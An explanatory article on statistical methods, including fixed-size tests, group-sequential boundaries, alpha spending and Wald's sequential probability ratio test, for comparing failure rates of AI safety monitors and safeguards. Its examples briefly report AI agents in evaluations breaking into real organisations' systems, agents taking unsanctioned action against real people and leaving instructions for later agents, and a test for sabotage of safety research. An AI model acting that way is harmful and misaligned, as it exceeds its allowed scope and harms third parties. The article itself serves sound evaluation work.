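# Sequential testing and adaptive allocation of trials when comparing AI safety methods

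## What is being compared, and why do rare failures make it expensive?

Sequential testing is a set of statistical procedures for deciding after each trial, based on the results so far, whether to run another. Adaptive allocation extends this to several competitors by using the results so far to choose which one gets the next trial. Both suit settings where each trial has a real downside, such as destroying a product in factory inspection or exposing a patient to a drug under study.

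People who test the safety of AI systems want to know which of several safety methods fails least often, but failures are rare and a single trial can take hours. A safety method is any monitor, safeguard or training intervention whose failure rate an evaluator wants to measure. A monitor is a program that reads an AI system's actions and raises an alarm. A safeguard, such as a filter, blocks certain requests or actions, and a training intervention changes the model itself. The statistical comparison uses only whether each trial passed or failed, so it doesn't depend on how the method works.

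### Rollouts and failure rates

A rollout is one complete evaluation trial, from the start of a scenario to a verdict of failure or no failure. The scenario might give an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, with tools) a coding job and an opportunity to do damage along the way. The evaluator has to decide what counts as one rollout before counting anything. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adjusting each to the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. Kaur also discusses a less obvious case. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts, a rate of 1.2% per prompt. But the model had answered every prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses, and Anthropic did not publish how many of those were harmful. Nobody outside the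 company can therefore compute the rate per response, which is the rate users would encounter.

The failure rate is the probability that a rollout from a stated distribution of scenarios ends in failure. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* expresses the same idea in symbols as the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from a distribution D. M(x) is the model's action on input x, and C is a detector that returns 1 if the action is catastrophic. The rate depends on D, since a method that fails in 0.5% of routine coding tasks might fail in 10% of tasks written by a determined attacker. A fair comparison therefore tests every method on the same distribution.

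A monitor that flags every rollout misses nothing, so a low miss rate alone doesn't show that a monitor is good. Before comparing miss rates, the evaluator should set the alarm thresholds so that every monitor flags the same share of harmless rollouts, say 1%. Kaur similarly points out that a red-team attack (a deliberate attempt to provoke harm) gives no information about whether a model is safe if the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models.

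Failure rates can also have different denominators. A monitor's miss rate is the share of *harmful* rollouts that it fails to flag. The overall rate of undetected harm is the share of *all* rollouts in which the model does harm and the monitor fails to flag it. This equals the rate of harm multiplied by the miss rate. If a model does harm in 5% of rollouts and the monitor misses 10% of those, the overall rate is 0.5%.

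The two can differ enormously in practice. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, or about 4 in 100,000, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that one set of its classifiers would have blocked all three incidents and another would have blocked two. These results are conditional on harm, so they don't measure how often a model starts such an attack, and three cases are far too few to rank the classifiers.

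Suppose five methods have true failure rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, which the evaluator does not know. The 0.5% and 2% methods form the standard pair. A fourfold difference in failures would matter a great deal to anyone deploying them, yet if the evaluator runs 50 rollouts of each, there is a 28% chance that neither fails. A pass rate alone does not show this uncertainty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals.

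### What a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator runs n rollouts of one method and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So

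p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 rollouts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 (the exact figures are 299 and 2,995). Even the best of the five methods, which has a 0.5% failure rate, gets through 300 rollouts without a failure only 22% of the time.

Real run counts are often well below 300. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the runs covered seven models and two simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, and the other five models shared 44, an average of fewer than nine each. In 10 of the 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and none of those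 10 involved the other five models. But nine runs without a failure only put a model's failure rate below 28%. If UK AISI had used all 122 runs on a single method and seen no failures, the bound would have been 2.4%, which does not rule out the 2% method of the standard pair.

UK AISI designed that exercise to compare the two networks, not to rank models by safety, so the small number of runs isn't a flaw in it. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Small run counts are normal in this work. In its tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, UK AISI averaged five runs for each recent model on its easier capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a system and retrieve hidden text.

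How far should a clean record move someone who is undecided? Kaur answers with a likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the model is risky, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 is no evidence at all. For n clean prompts the ratio is

[(1 − p_risky) / (1 − p_acceptable)]ⁿ.

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, with a harm rate of 0.1% for the risky model and 0.05% for the acceptable one. The ratio is 0.77. Someone who starts at even odds, runs all 520 prompts and sees no harm should still assign about 44% probability to the risky hypothesis.

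Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief under a fixed budget. For clean records, the ceiling falls as harm gets rarer. If the acceptable rate is half the risky one, shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts at a risky rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. With a maximum of 100,000 prompts, a clean record cannot shift the odds even twofold when the risky rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

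The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, and it assumes independent trials. At 1% against 0.5%, the same 520 clean prompts shift the odds by a factor of nearly 14. For the standard pair, which has a wider gap, 520 clean rollouts would shift them by a factor of about 2,700, which is strong evidence. But the 0.5% method produces such a record only 7% of the time. At failure rates like these, the evaluator will usually see some failures from both methods and has to compare the counts.

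### How many rollouts separate two methods

The null hypothesis is the claim that the evaluator tries to refute, here that the two methods fail equally often. The false-positive risk, α, is the probability of declaring a difference when none exists. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size when it exists, and β is the probability of missing it, so power is 1 − β.

Say the evaluator runs n rollouts of each method, and the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, with p₂ the larger. The gap between the two observed rates scatters around the true gap with a standard error of

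√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

To keep the false-positive risk at α, the evaluator declares a difference only if the observed gap exceeds z_α standard errors, where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For 5% it is 1.645. To reach the desired power, the true gap has to lie another z_β standard errors beyond that line. So the true gap must equal z_α + z_β standard errors, and solving for n gives the number of rollouts per method:

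n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For the standard pair, with a 5% one-sided risk (the evaluator tests for a difference in one direction only) and 95% power, the first factor is (1.645 + 1.645)² = 10.82. The bracket is 0.004975 + 0.0196 = 0.024575, and the squared gap is 0.015² = 0.000225. This gives n = 1,182, or roughly 1,200 rollouts per method and 2,400 in total. The formula assumes that the evaluator fixes n beforehand and tests for a difference only once, at the end. The error guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator stops as soon as one method seems ahead.

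The same calculation for the best method against each of the other four, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Failure rates | Rollouts per method, 80% power | Rollouts per method, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% against 8% | 90 | 150 |
| 0.5% against 4% | 220 | 380 |
| 0.5% against 2% | 680 | 1,180 |
| 0.5% against 1% | 3,680 | 6,440 |

The top row is a rough estimate, because the better method fails less than once on average in 150 rollouts and the normal approximation is poor at such low counts. The bottom row requires the most rollouts. Distinguishing the best method from the runner-up takes more than five times as many as distinguishing it from the 2% method.

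Kaur gets the same 3,679 for the bottom row at 80% power, and compares it with the 299 prompts with no harmful responses that are enough to bound a single model's harm rate at 1%. A test large enough to show that a method is tolerable can therefore be less than a tenth of the size needed to show that it is better than another.

When the ratio between the two failure rates is fixed, the number of trials needed per method grows as 1/p, so rarer failures require more trials. For example, dividing both rates by ten gives 0.05% and 0.2%, which keeps the ratio at four to one. The bracket in the formula shrinks about tenfold and the squared gap shrinks a hundredfold, so n grows tenfold, to about 12,000 per method. Dividing both rates by ten again raises n to about 120,000.

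Rare failures increase the number of rollouts needed because nearly all the information comes from failures, and the evaluator needs about the same number of them whatever the rate. In the standard pair, 1,182 rollouts per method produce on average 6 failures from the better method and 24 from the worse. If both failure rates were a tenth as high, it would take ten times as many rollouts to produce the same averages. For very rare catastrophes, Alignment Research Center warns that even billions of samples might not contain a single one.

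When comparing monitors, the evaluator can partly avoid this problem by staging harm in every rollout and comparing miss rates directly. If the standard pair are two monitors on a model that does harm in 5% of rollouts, their miss rates are 10% and 40%, and the formula gives only about 40 staged rollouts per monitor. This test ranks the monitors on staged harm, which may not resemble real harm, and the evaluator still needs to know the 5% figure to calculate the overall rate of undetected harm.

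### What the rollouts cost

The price of a rollout varies by a factor of several hundred. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 rollouts of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Long cyber tasks cost more. UK AISI puts the average run at around $10, and the most expensive below $60, when agents may use up to 50 million tokens (word fragments). PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate published machine-learning papers, costs more still. Its rollouts are as long as some safety scenarios, though it is not a safety test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, gives $400 per rollout for one agent, plus $66 for grading.

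Multiplying those prices by the fixed sample sizes at 95% power gives the bill for both methods together:

| Price per rollout | 0.5% against 2% (2,360 rollouts) | 0.5% against 1% (12,880 rollouts) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.84 | $4,300 | $23,700 |
| $10 | $23,600 | $128,800 |
| $466 | $1.1 million | $6.0 million |

Cutting rollouts short to save money is risky, because an agent that runs out of tokens never reaches the step where it might have failed. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved around 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and that no model completed one particular simulated network attack with less than 30 million.

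Grading adds to the cost of each trial. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), generating 24 rollouts cost $14.36, and grading them once cost between $9.81 and $80.92 depending on the grading system, or 0.7 to 5.6 times as much. Automated graders also make mistakes, which matter more when true failures are rare. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no instance of it. Their automated grader flagged some rollouts as sabotage, but human reviewers checked a subset of these and found that all of them were false positives. If a grader wrongly flags one clean rollout in a hundred, a method with a true failure rate of 0.5% will show about two false failures for each real one. People have to check the flagged rollouts, so the cost of a trial should include their labour.

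Rollouts also take time. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, the 2,360 rollouts for the standard pair add up to 2.7 years of agent time. Evaluators can run many rollouts at once, and Kapoor and colleagues spread theirs over hundreds of virtual machines to cut the wait from weeks to hours. Outside testers often can't do that. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that they often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage caps. This limits how many rollouts they can run, even if someone else pays.

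## Why can an evaluator not stop as soon as the result looks clear?

The 5% false-positive risk holds only if the evaluator tests once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Suppose the evaluator is about halfway through the 1,182 rollouts per method that the standard pair needs. After 600 rollouts of each, one method has failed 2 times and the other 11. The gap is 2.5 standard errors, well beyond the 1.645 that the test requires at the end, and stopping now would save more than a thousand rollouts. But an evaluator who stops at 600 because the gap looks clear would also have stopped at 300 or 900 if it had looked clear then, and each additional check increases the risk of stopping on a difference produced by chance.

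Statisticians call this optional stopping. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* distinguishes it from sequential analysis, in which the researcher also checks the results repeatedly but applies a stricter threshold each time, so that the total risk of a false positive stays at 5%.

### How fast the risk grows

Let z be the observed gap divided by its standard error. If the two methods fail equally often, z fluctuates around zero as results arrive, and at any one look it has a 5% chance of being beyond the 5% significance threshold. A fixed-size test checks z only once, and checking more often raises the risk of a false positive. For a nominal 5% test with equally spaced looks, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that the risk is 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter on clinical trials, gives a risk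 of 19% after 10 looks and includes a check of that figure using 10,000 simulated trials of a treatment with no effect.

Ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which is higher than the chance for ten looks at accumulating data. Those looks are correlated because each one includes all the earlier rollouts. The correlation between z after n rollouts and z after a larger number m is √(n/m), which is 0.71 for 600 and 1,200 rollouts.

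This protection fades as the data grow. The correlation between z at 100 rollouts and z at 10,000 is only 0.1, so the two values are nearly independent. Checking at 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 rollouts and so on therefore amounts to running an endless series of nearly independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and eventually one of them will produce one. A higher threshold only delays this. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) points out that z eventually crosses any constant threshold with probability 1, however high, by a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm.

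A false positive is certain only with unlimited rollouts, and its probability rises slowly toward 1. For an evaluator with a few thousand rollouts, the first few looks at the data matter more, because five looks nearly triple the risk of a false positive.

### Extending an inconclusive test

Running more rollouts because a result falls just short of significance is the same error as stopping as soon as it looks clear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for robot-control policies, which researchers often compare on only 10 to 60 trials each. If a fixed-size test fails to separate two policies, the paper describes adding trials and testing again as p-hacking, a search for significance that invalidates the error guarantee.

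Suppose an evaluator compares two methods with equal failure rates, using a one-sided 5% test. The evaluator runs 1,200 rollouts of each and, if the result isn't significant, runs another 1,200 of each and tests all the data together. Testing twice raises the false-positive risk from 5% to 8%. The risk is higher still after a near miss. If z is 1.5 after the first batch, the combined z will exceed the significance threshold of 1.645 about 20% of the time, even though the methods don't differ.

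### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

A simple fix is to keep the repeated looks at the data but use a stricter threshold for each one. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that testing at a threshold of 1.07% instead of 5% brings the overall risk of a false positive across ten looks back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He also insisted that researchers specify the number and timing of the looks in the protocol beforehand.

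Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, turned this into a general method called a group-sequential design. The researcher divides the trial into equal groups of patients, tests all the accumulated data after each group, and stops if z crosses a boundary. Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, and its height depends on the number of planned looks. For five looks and a one-sided 5% risk, it is 2.12.

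In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls with each look. At look k of K it equals C√(K/k), where C is the constant that makes the total risk 5%. For five looks C is 1.75, so the boundary falls from 3.92 at the first look to 1.75 at the last. The standard error of the difference in failure counts grows as √k, so a boundary on z that shrinks as 1/√k corresponds to a fixed excess of failures. If the standard pair's rates are as planned, the evaluator stops at the first look where one method has about ten more failures than the other.

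Lan and DeMets tabulate both boundaries for five equally spaced looks, together with a third that spreads the risk evenly over the trial:

| Look | Share of planned rollouts | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Risk spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.12 | 3.92 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.12 | 2.77 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.12 | 2.26 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.12 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.12 | 1.75 | 1.96 |

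Using a stricter threshold at each look reduces power, so the evaluator has to plan for a larger maximum number of rollouts. In an example from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a trial that needs 168 patients with a single test needs up to 200 with five Pocock looks. The same proportion would raise the standard pair from 1,182 to about 1,400 rollouts per method, in five batches of 280. The average z at the second look would then be about 2.26, above the threshold of 2.12, so more than half of such evaluations would stop by 560 rollouts per method. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary would raise the maximum only to about 1,200, but the evaluator would typically stop later, at the third look, after about 720 rollouts per method.

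Pocock's boundary suits an evaluator who has little idea how large the difference is and wants to stop quickly if it is large. Its drawback is that a z of 1.9 at the last look doesn't count as significant, though it would have in a fixed-size test, and clinicians find that hard to accept. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes the last look almost an ordinary test and requires an extreme result to stop early. That caution makes sense for safety methods, because a first batch may contain only one or two failures from the better method.

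### Spending the risk as the data arrive

Both designs assume that the researcher fixes the number of looks in advance and spaces them equally. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave 3,837 patients either propranolol or a placebo, showed how real trials depart from these assumptions. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes how the trial's monitoring board planned seven looks with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the fifth look, the z statistic came close to the boundary. At the sixth, it reached 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23, and the board stopped the trial almost a year early. But the board had scheduled its meetings by calendar date, so the number of deaths between looks varied. Critics also asked what would have happened to the boundary if the board had called an extra meeting between the fifth and sixth looks.

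Lan and DeMets's answer is alpha spending. Instead of choosing boundaries, the researcher chooses a function α*(t) that states how much of the total risk α may be used up by the time a fraction t of the planned data has arrived. It rises from 0 at t = 0 to α at t = 1. Two common choices, which closely reproduce the O'Brien–Fleming and Pocock boundaries respectively, are

α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2}/√t)

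α*(t) = α ln[1 + (e − 1)t],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With α = 5%, z_{α/2} is 1.96. The Pocock-type function then releases 3.1% by the halfway point, and the O'Brien–Fleming type only 0.6%.

The evaluator uses the function to calculate a boundary at each look. When 20% of the rollouts are in, the Pocock-type function allows a 1.48% chance of a false positive. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.18 with that probability, so 2.18 is the boundary. At 40%, the total allowed rises to 2.62%, and the new boundary is set so that the chance of first crossing at this look equals the extra 1.14%. Software calculates this boundary as 2.14 by numerical integration. Each boundary depends only on the looks so far, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how many more there will be.

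This makes small departures from the plan harmless. *Sequential Analysis* works through a study that planned its first look at 66 of 198 observations but took it at 76. The threshold for that look rises from 2.26% to 2.53%, and the threshold for the next one falls from 2.17% to 2.04%. Evaluators also miss their planned counts when agents crash or a developer withdraws access early. If access ends at 60% of the plan for reasons unrelated to the results, the evaluator can spend all the remaining risk on one last test.

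However, the timing of looks must not depend on the results. An evaluator who schedules an extra look because z is approaching the boundary breaks this rule and can raise the false-positive risk. DeMets and Lan report that the increase is usually very small with the common spending functions, even if the researcher more than doubles the frequency of looks when a strong trend appears. But someone who tries hard to exploit the method can double the risk.

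### Why batches fit this work

Rollouts in a safety evaluation often arrive in batches. An evaluator with 560 virtual machines can run 280 rollouts of each of two methods at once, and if each rollout takes 10 hours, no verdicts arrive until then. During that time, a rule that allows a stop after every single rollout, such as Wald's sequential probability ratio test, would have little data to use.

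A few looks also bring most of the benefit. *Sequential Analysis* calculates that a Pocock design with 90% power and two looks, one halfway and one at the end, needs 22% fewer observations on average than a fixed-size test if the difference is as large as planned. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* calculates that three looks raise the saving only to 28%. The O'Brien–Fleming design with three looks saves 20%. If the methods are equal, Pocock needs 14% more observations than a fixed-size test and O'Brien–Fleming needs 1% more, because the evaluator nearly always continues to the maximum sample size, which is larger than the fixed-size test's. For the standard pair at $466 per rollout, a 28% saving would be worth about $300,000.

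In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) tried Pocock-type boundaries on AI models. They used stored results from a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models and compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50, adding examples in batches of 100. When two models differed by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, the test typically ran through the full benchmark without reaching a conclusion.

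They also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. That comparison favors the sequential method, which could use up to 14,400 examples when a pair was close. As they acknowledge, a fixed-size test has more power for the same number of examples. The savings on clear differences are more convincing, but they may not carry over to safety evaluations. A leaderboard score averages thousands of answers, many of them wrong, while a safety evaluator may have only six failures to work with.

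### Where the plan runs out

Like the fixed-size formula, these boundaries assume that z follows a normal distribution. Pocock derived exact results for normally distributed measurements with a known variance, and Arviv and colleagues list approximate normality among their assumptions. The assumption breaks down when there are few failures, first at the early looks.

Suppose that after the first batch of 280 rollouts each, one method has no failures and the other has five. With the standard error estimated from the observed rates, z is 2.26, which crosses Pocock's boundary of 2.12. Under the normal approximation, the probability of such a result is 1.2% if the methods are equal. But if they are equal, each failure is equally likely to come from either method, so the chance that all five come from the second is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. An evaluator who stopped here would be relying on a probability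 less than half the correct one. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary of 3.92 makes this mistake unlikely, because five failures are far too few to cross it, but it also almost rules out stopping at the first look. Calculating the probabilities directly from the failure counts is a more accurate solution.

Early stopping also exaggerates the difference between the methods, even when the stopping boundaries are exact. An evaluator stops when the observed gap happens to be large, so on average that gap overestimates the true one. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials with a true effect of 0.35 and ten Pocock looks. The trials that reached significance had an average estimated effect of 0.53, about 50% above the true value. The false positive rate stays at 5%, but an evaluator who uses the two observed failure rates to predict incidents in deployment will overstate the benefit of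 the better method unless the analysis corrects for early stopping.

The evaluator can stop before the planned maximum for any reason, including lack of money. Stopping early without declaring a winner reduces power but doesn't add to the false-positive risk. Continuing past the maximum does add to it. Suppose the final look of an O'Brien–Fleming design gives a z of 1.70 against the boundary of 1.75. The evaluator has used the whole 5%, so another test on the same data plus one more batch would push the total risk above that level. Alpha spending doesn't solve this, because the decision to continue would depend on the near miss. An evaluator who wants the option to continue needs a method without a final look, such as confidence sequences. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) contrasts these with the prespecified schedules of group-sequential designs.

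## How does the sequential probability ratio test decide when to stop?

In the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the evaluator chooses two failure rates to compare. After every rollout, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far under one rate by their probability under the other, and stops once this ratio is high or low enough. The test has no preset limit on the number of rollouts.

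The idea comes from factory inspection. *Sequential Analysis* recounts that in 1929 Dodge and Romig proposed inspecting a second sample from a batch of goods only if the first was inconclusive. Abraham Wald's test allowed a decision after every item. According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, he developed it in 1943 at Columbia University to decide whether a batch of shells met its specification while testing as few as possible. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

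The sequential probability ratio test is simplest to use when testing one safety method against a tolerated failure rate. Comparing two methods whose failure rates are both unknown requires an additional step.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose the evaluator considers a failure rate of 0.2% acceptable and a rate of 1% unacceptable. Call these p₀ and p₁. When k of n rollouts end in failure, Kaur's likelihood ratio for a clean record becomes

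λ = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In this example each failure multiplies λ by 1%/0.2% = 5, and each clean rollout multiplies it by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a running sum. Each failure adds ln 5 = 1.609 and each clean rollout subtracts 0.00805, so one failure offsets about 200 clean rollouts.

The SPRT has two thresholds, A < 1 and B > 1. After each rollout, the evaluator accepts the method if λ ≤ A, rejects it if λ ≥ B, and otherwise runs another rollout.

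### Wald's thresholds

The test has probability α of wrongly rejecting a method whose failure rate is 0.2%, and probability β of wrongly accepting one whose failure rate is 1%. For a safety method, the second error is usually the dangerous one.

The thresholds follow from a short argument. Take any sequence of results that ends in rejection. Since λ is at least B at that point, the sequence is at least B times as likely at the 1% rate as at the 0.2% rate. Now add up the probabilities of all such sequences. At the 1% rate they come to 1 − β, and at the 0.2% rate they come to α, so

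1 − β ≥ Bα.

The same argument for sequences that end in acceptance gives β ≤ A(1 − α). If λ landed exactly on a threshold whenever the test stopped, both inequalities would be equalities. Wald treated them as such and solved for the thresholds:

B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α).

Neither formula contains p₀ or p₁, so with both risks at 5%, B is 19 and A is 1/19 whatever the two failure rates are. The rates only determine how fast λ moves towards a threshold.

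Kaur gives the number of failure-free rollouts needed to bring the ratio down to a value τ as n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]. With τ = 1/19, the evaluator can accept the method after 366 rollouts in a row without a failure. Each failure raises the requirement by about 200 rollouts. Lowering β from 5% to 1% raises the number of failure-free rollouts needed from 366 to 566.

| Failures so far | Reject if the latest failure came by rollout | Accept at rollout |
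|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 366 |
| 1 | – | 567 |
| 2 | 36 | 768 |
| 3 | 237 | 969 |
| 4 | 438 | 1,170 |

One failure is never enough to reject, because even on the first rollout it raises λ only to 5. Two failures are enough if both come within the first 36 rollouts.

The rule of three requires 299 clean rollouts to put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The SPRT requires 366 because a failure doesn't end the test. A method with a 1% failure rate has a 2.5% chance of completing 366 rollouts without a failure. If it fails once, it can still pass at rollout 567, and if it fails twice, at rollout 768. Its total probability of passing, including these later chances, must stay within 5%.

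In practice λ ends past the threshold, which statisticians call overshoot. A clean rollout lowers λ by less than 1%, so the test accepts at almost exactly 1/19. But a failure multiplies λ by five, so a test that rejects can end with λ anywhere from 19 to nearly 95. Calculating the probabilities directly from the rule gives a 2.9% risk of rejecting a method with a 0.2% failure rate and a 5.1% risk of accepting one with a 1% failure rate.

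TU Berlin notes that the true risks are typically smaller than the targets, but here the more important risk is slightly larger than its target. An evaluator who needs a strict guarantee can use B = 1/α = 20 and A = β = 1/20. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that these thresholds keep each risk at or below its target. They lengthen the clean run only slightly, from 366 to 373 rollouts.

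### How many rollouts the test takes on average

The number of rollouts, N, now depends on luck, but Wald found a simple way to estimate its average. Let Z be the change in ln λ from one rollout. Wald's identity relates the average value of ln λ at the end of the test to the average length of the test:

E[ln λ at the end] = E[N] × E[Z].

This holds even when N depends on the results, because the decision to run the tenth rollout, say, uses only the first nine. On average, the tenth therefore adds E[Z] times the probability that the test gets that far. Adding up those probabilities over every possible rollout gives E[N].

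At the end of the test, ln λ is close to either ln A or ln B. For a method with the acceptable rate p₀, it is near ln B with probability α and near ln A with probability 1 − α. For a method with the unacceptable rate p₁, the probabilities are 1 − β and β. Dividing by the average step gives

E₀[N] ≈ [α ln B + (1 − α) ln A] / E₀[Z]

E₁[N] ≈ [(1 − β) ln B + β ln A] / E₁[Z].

If a method's true rate is 0.2%, each rollout changes the log-likelihood ratio by an average of 0.002 × 1.609 − 0.998 × 0.00805 = −0.00481. The log-likelihood ratio averages (0.05 − 0.95) × 2.944 = −2.650 when the test stops, so the test takes an average of about −2.650 / −0.00481 = 551 rollouts. If the true rate is 1%, the average change is 0.00813 per rollout and the test takes an average of about 326 rollouts.

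These figures don't account for overshoot. An exact calculation gives 573 rollouts for the 0.2% method and 397 for the 1% method. The 397 is more than a fifth above Wald's estimate because a test that ends in rejection nearly always overshoots. When failures are rare and each one changes the ratio a lot, Wald's formula gives at best a rough estimate of how many rollouts the test will need.

A fixed-size test with the same targets needs 913 rollouts and accepts the method if it fails at most four times. On average, the SPRT needs 37% fewer rollouts for an acceptable method that fails 0.2% of the time, and 57% fewer for a method that fails 1% of the time. For the acceptable method, the saving would be about $158,000 at $466 per rollout, or $3,400 at $10 per rollout.

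### Testing a claimed saving of 40%

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, use the SPRT to decide when an evaluator may conclude that an AI model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than a threshold rate. The paper is on the 2026 site of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), probably as a workshop paper. The statistics are the same as for a safety method, with success at the dangerous task counted as a failure. The paper reports that several widely cited evaluations used too few trials to support their claims that a capability was absent. It also claims that an SPRT gives the same guarantees as a fixed-size test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

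Wald's formula supports a saving of about that size. In the example above, 551 rollouts instead of 913 is a saving of 40%, or 37% after allowing for overshoot. With rates of 0.5% and 1%, which are harder to tell apart, the formula gives about 1,710 rollouts against roughly 3,150 for a fixed-size test, a saving of 46%.

But "truly absent" could also mean that the model never succeeds. Every trial is then clean, and the SPRT stops after 366 trials. That is 60% fewer than 913, but 22% more than the 299 trials of a fixed-size test that allows no successes. If the evaluator sets the lower rate to zero, a single success rules out that rate and ends the test. Without a success, the SPRT also needs 299 clean trials, so it saves no trials over the fixed-size test.

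A saving of 40% is therefore realistic compared with a fixed-size test that tolerates a few successes. An evaluator who is confident of seeing no successes can do better with the simpler test that allows none, but after a single success the evaluator can no longer conclude that the capability is absent, however many trials follow.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other test whose two error risks are no larger than the SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average, whether the true rate is p₀ or p₁.

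*The sequential probability ratio test* points out that a test cannot reach a decision faster on good methods by being slower on bad ones.

In the proof, a hypothetical evaluator pays a fixed price for each rollout and a penalty for each wrong verdict. Money already spent can't be recovered, so the best decision at any point depends only on the current probability that the method is unacceptable. The best policy is to continue while that probability lies between two limits. The results affect the probability only through λ, so these limits are equivalent to limits on λ, and the best policy is an SPRT. For any starting probability, the price and penalties can be chosen so that the same two thresholds on λ are best, which is why one test minimises both averages.

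The theorem assumes independent rollouts with a constant failure rate, and it applies only to the average test length at the two named rates. It does not cover the longest runs or methods whose true failure rate differs from both.

It also counts only rollouts, not waiting time. An evaluator who runs rollouts in batches of 100 can check λ only at the end of each batch. The bounds on the error risks still hold, because λ is at least B whenever the evaluator rejects and at most A whenever the evaluator accepts. Batching does require some extra rollouts. For example, a clean record now leads to acceptance after 400 rollouts instead of 366.

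### Naming two rates in advance

The evaluator has to choose both the acceptable and unacceptable rates before seeing any results, and the choice greatly affects how many rollouts the test needs. By Wald's formula, raising the acceptable rate from 0.2% to 0.5% while leaving the unacceptable rate at 1% increases the average test length for an acceptable method from about 551 rollouts to 1,710. The unacceptable rate can come from a policy on tolerable risk. The acceptable rate is more arbitrary, since it sets how good a method has to be before the evaluator wants a high chance of accepting it.

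An evaluator who adjusts the rates once results start to arrive loses the error guarantee, for the same reason as one who stops a fixed-size test early.

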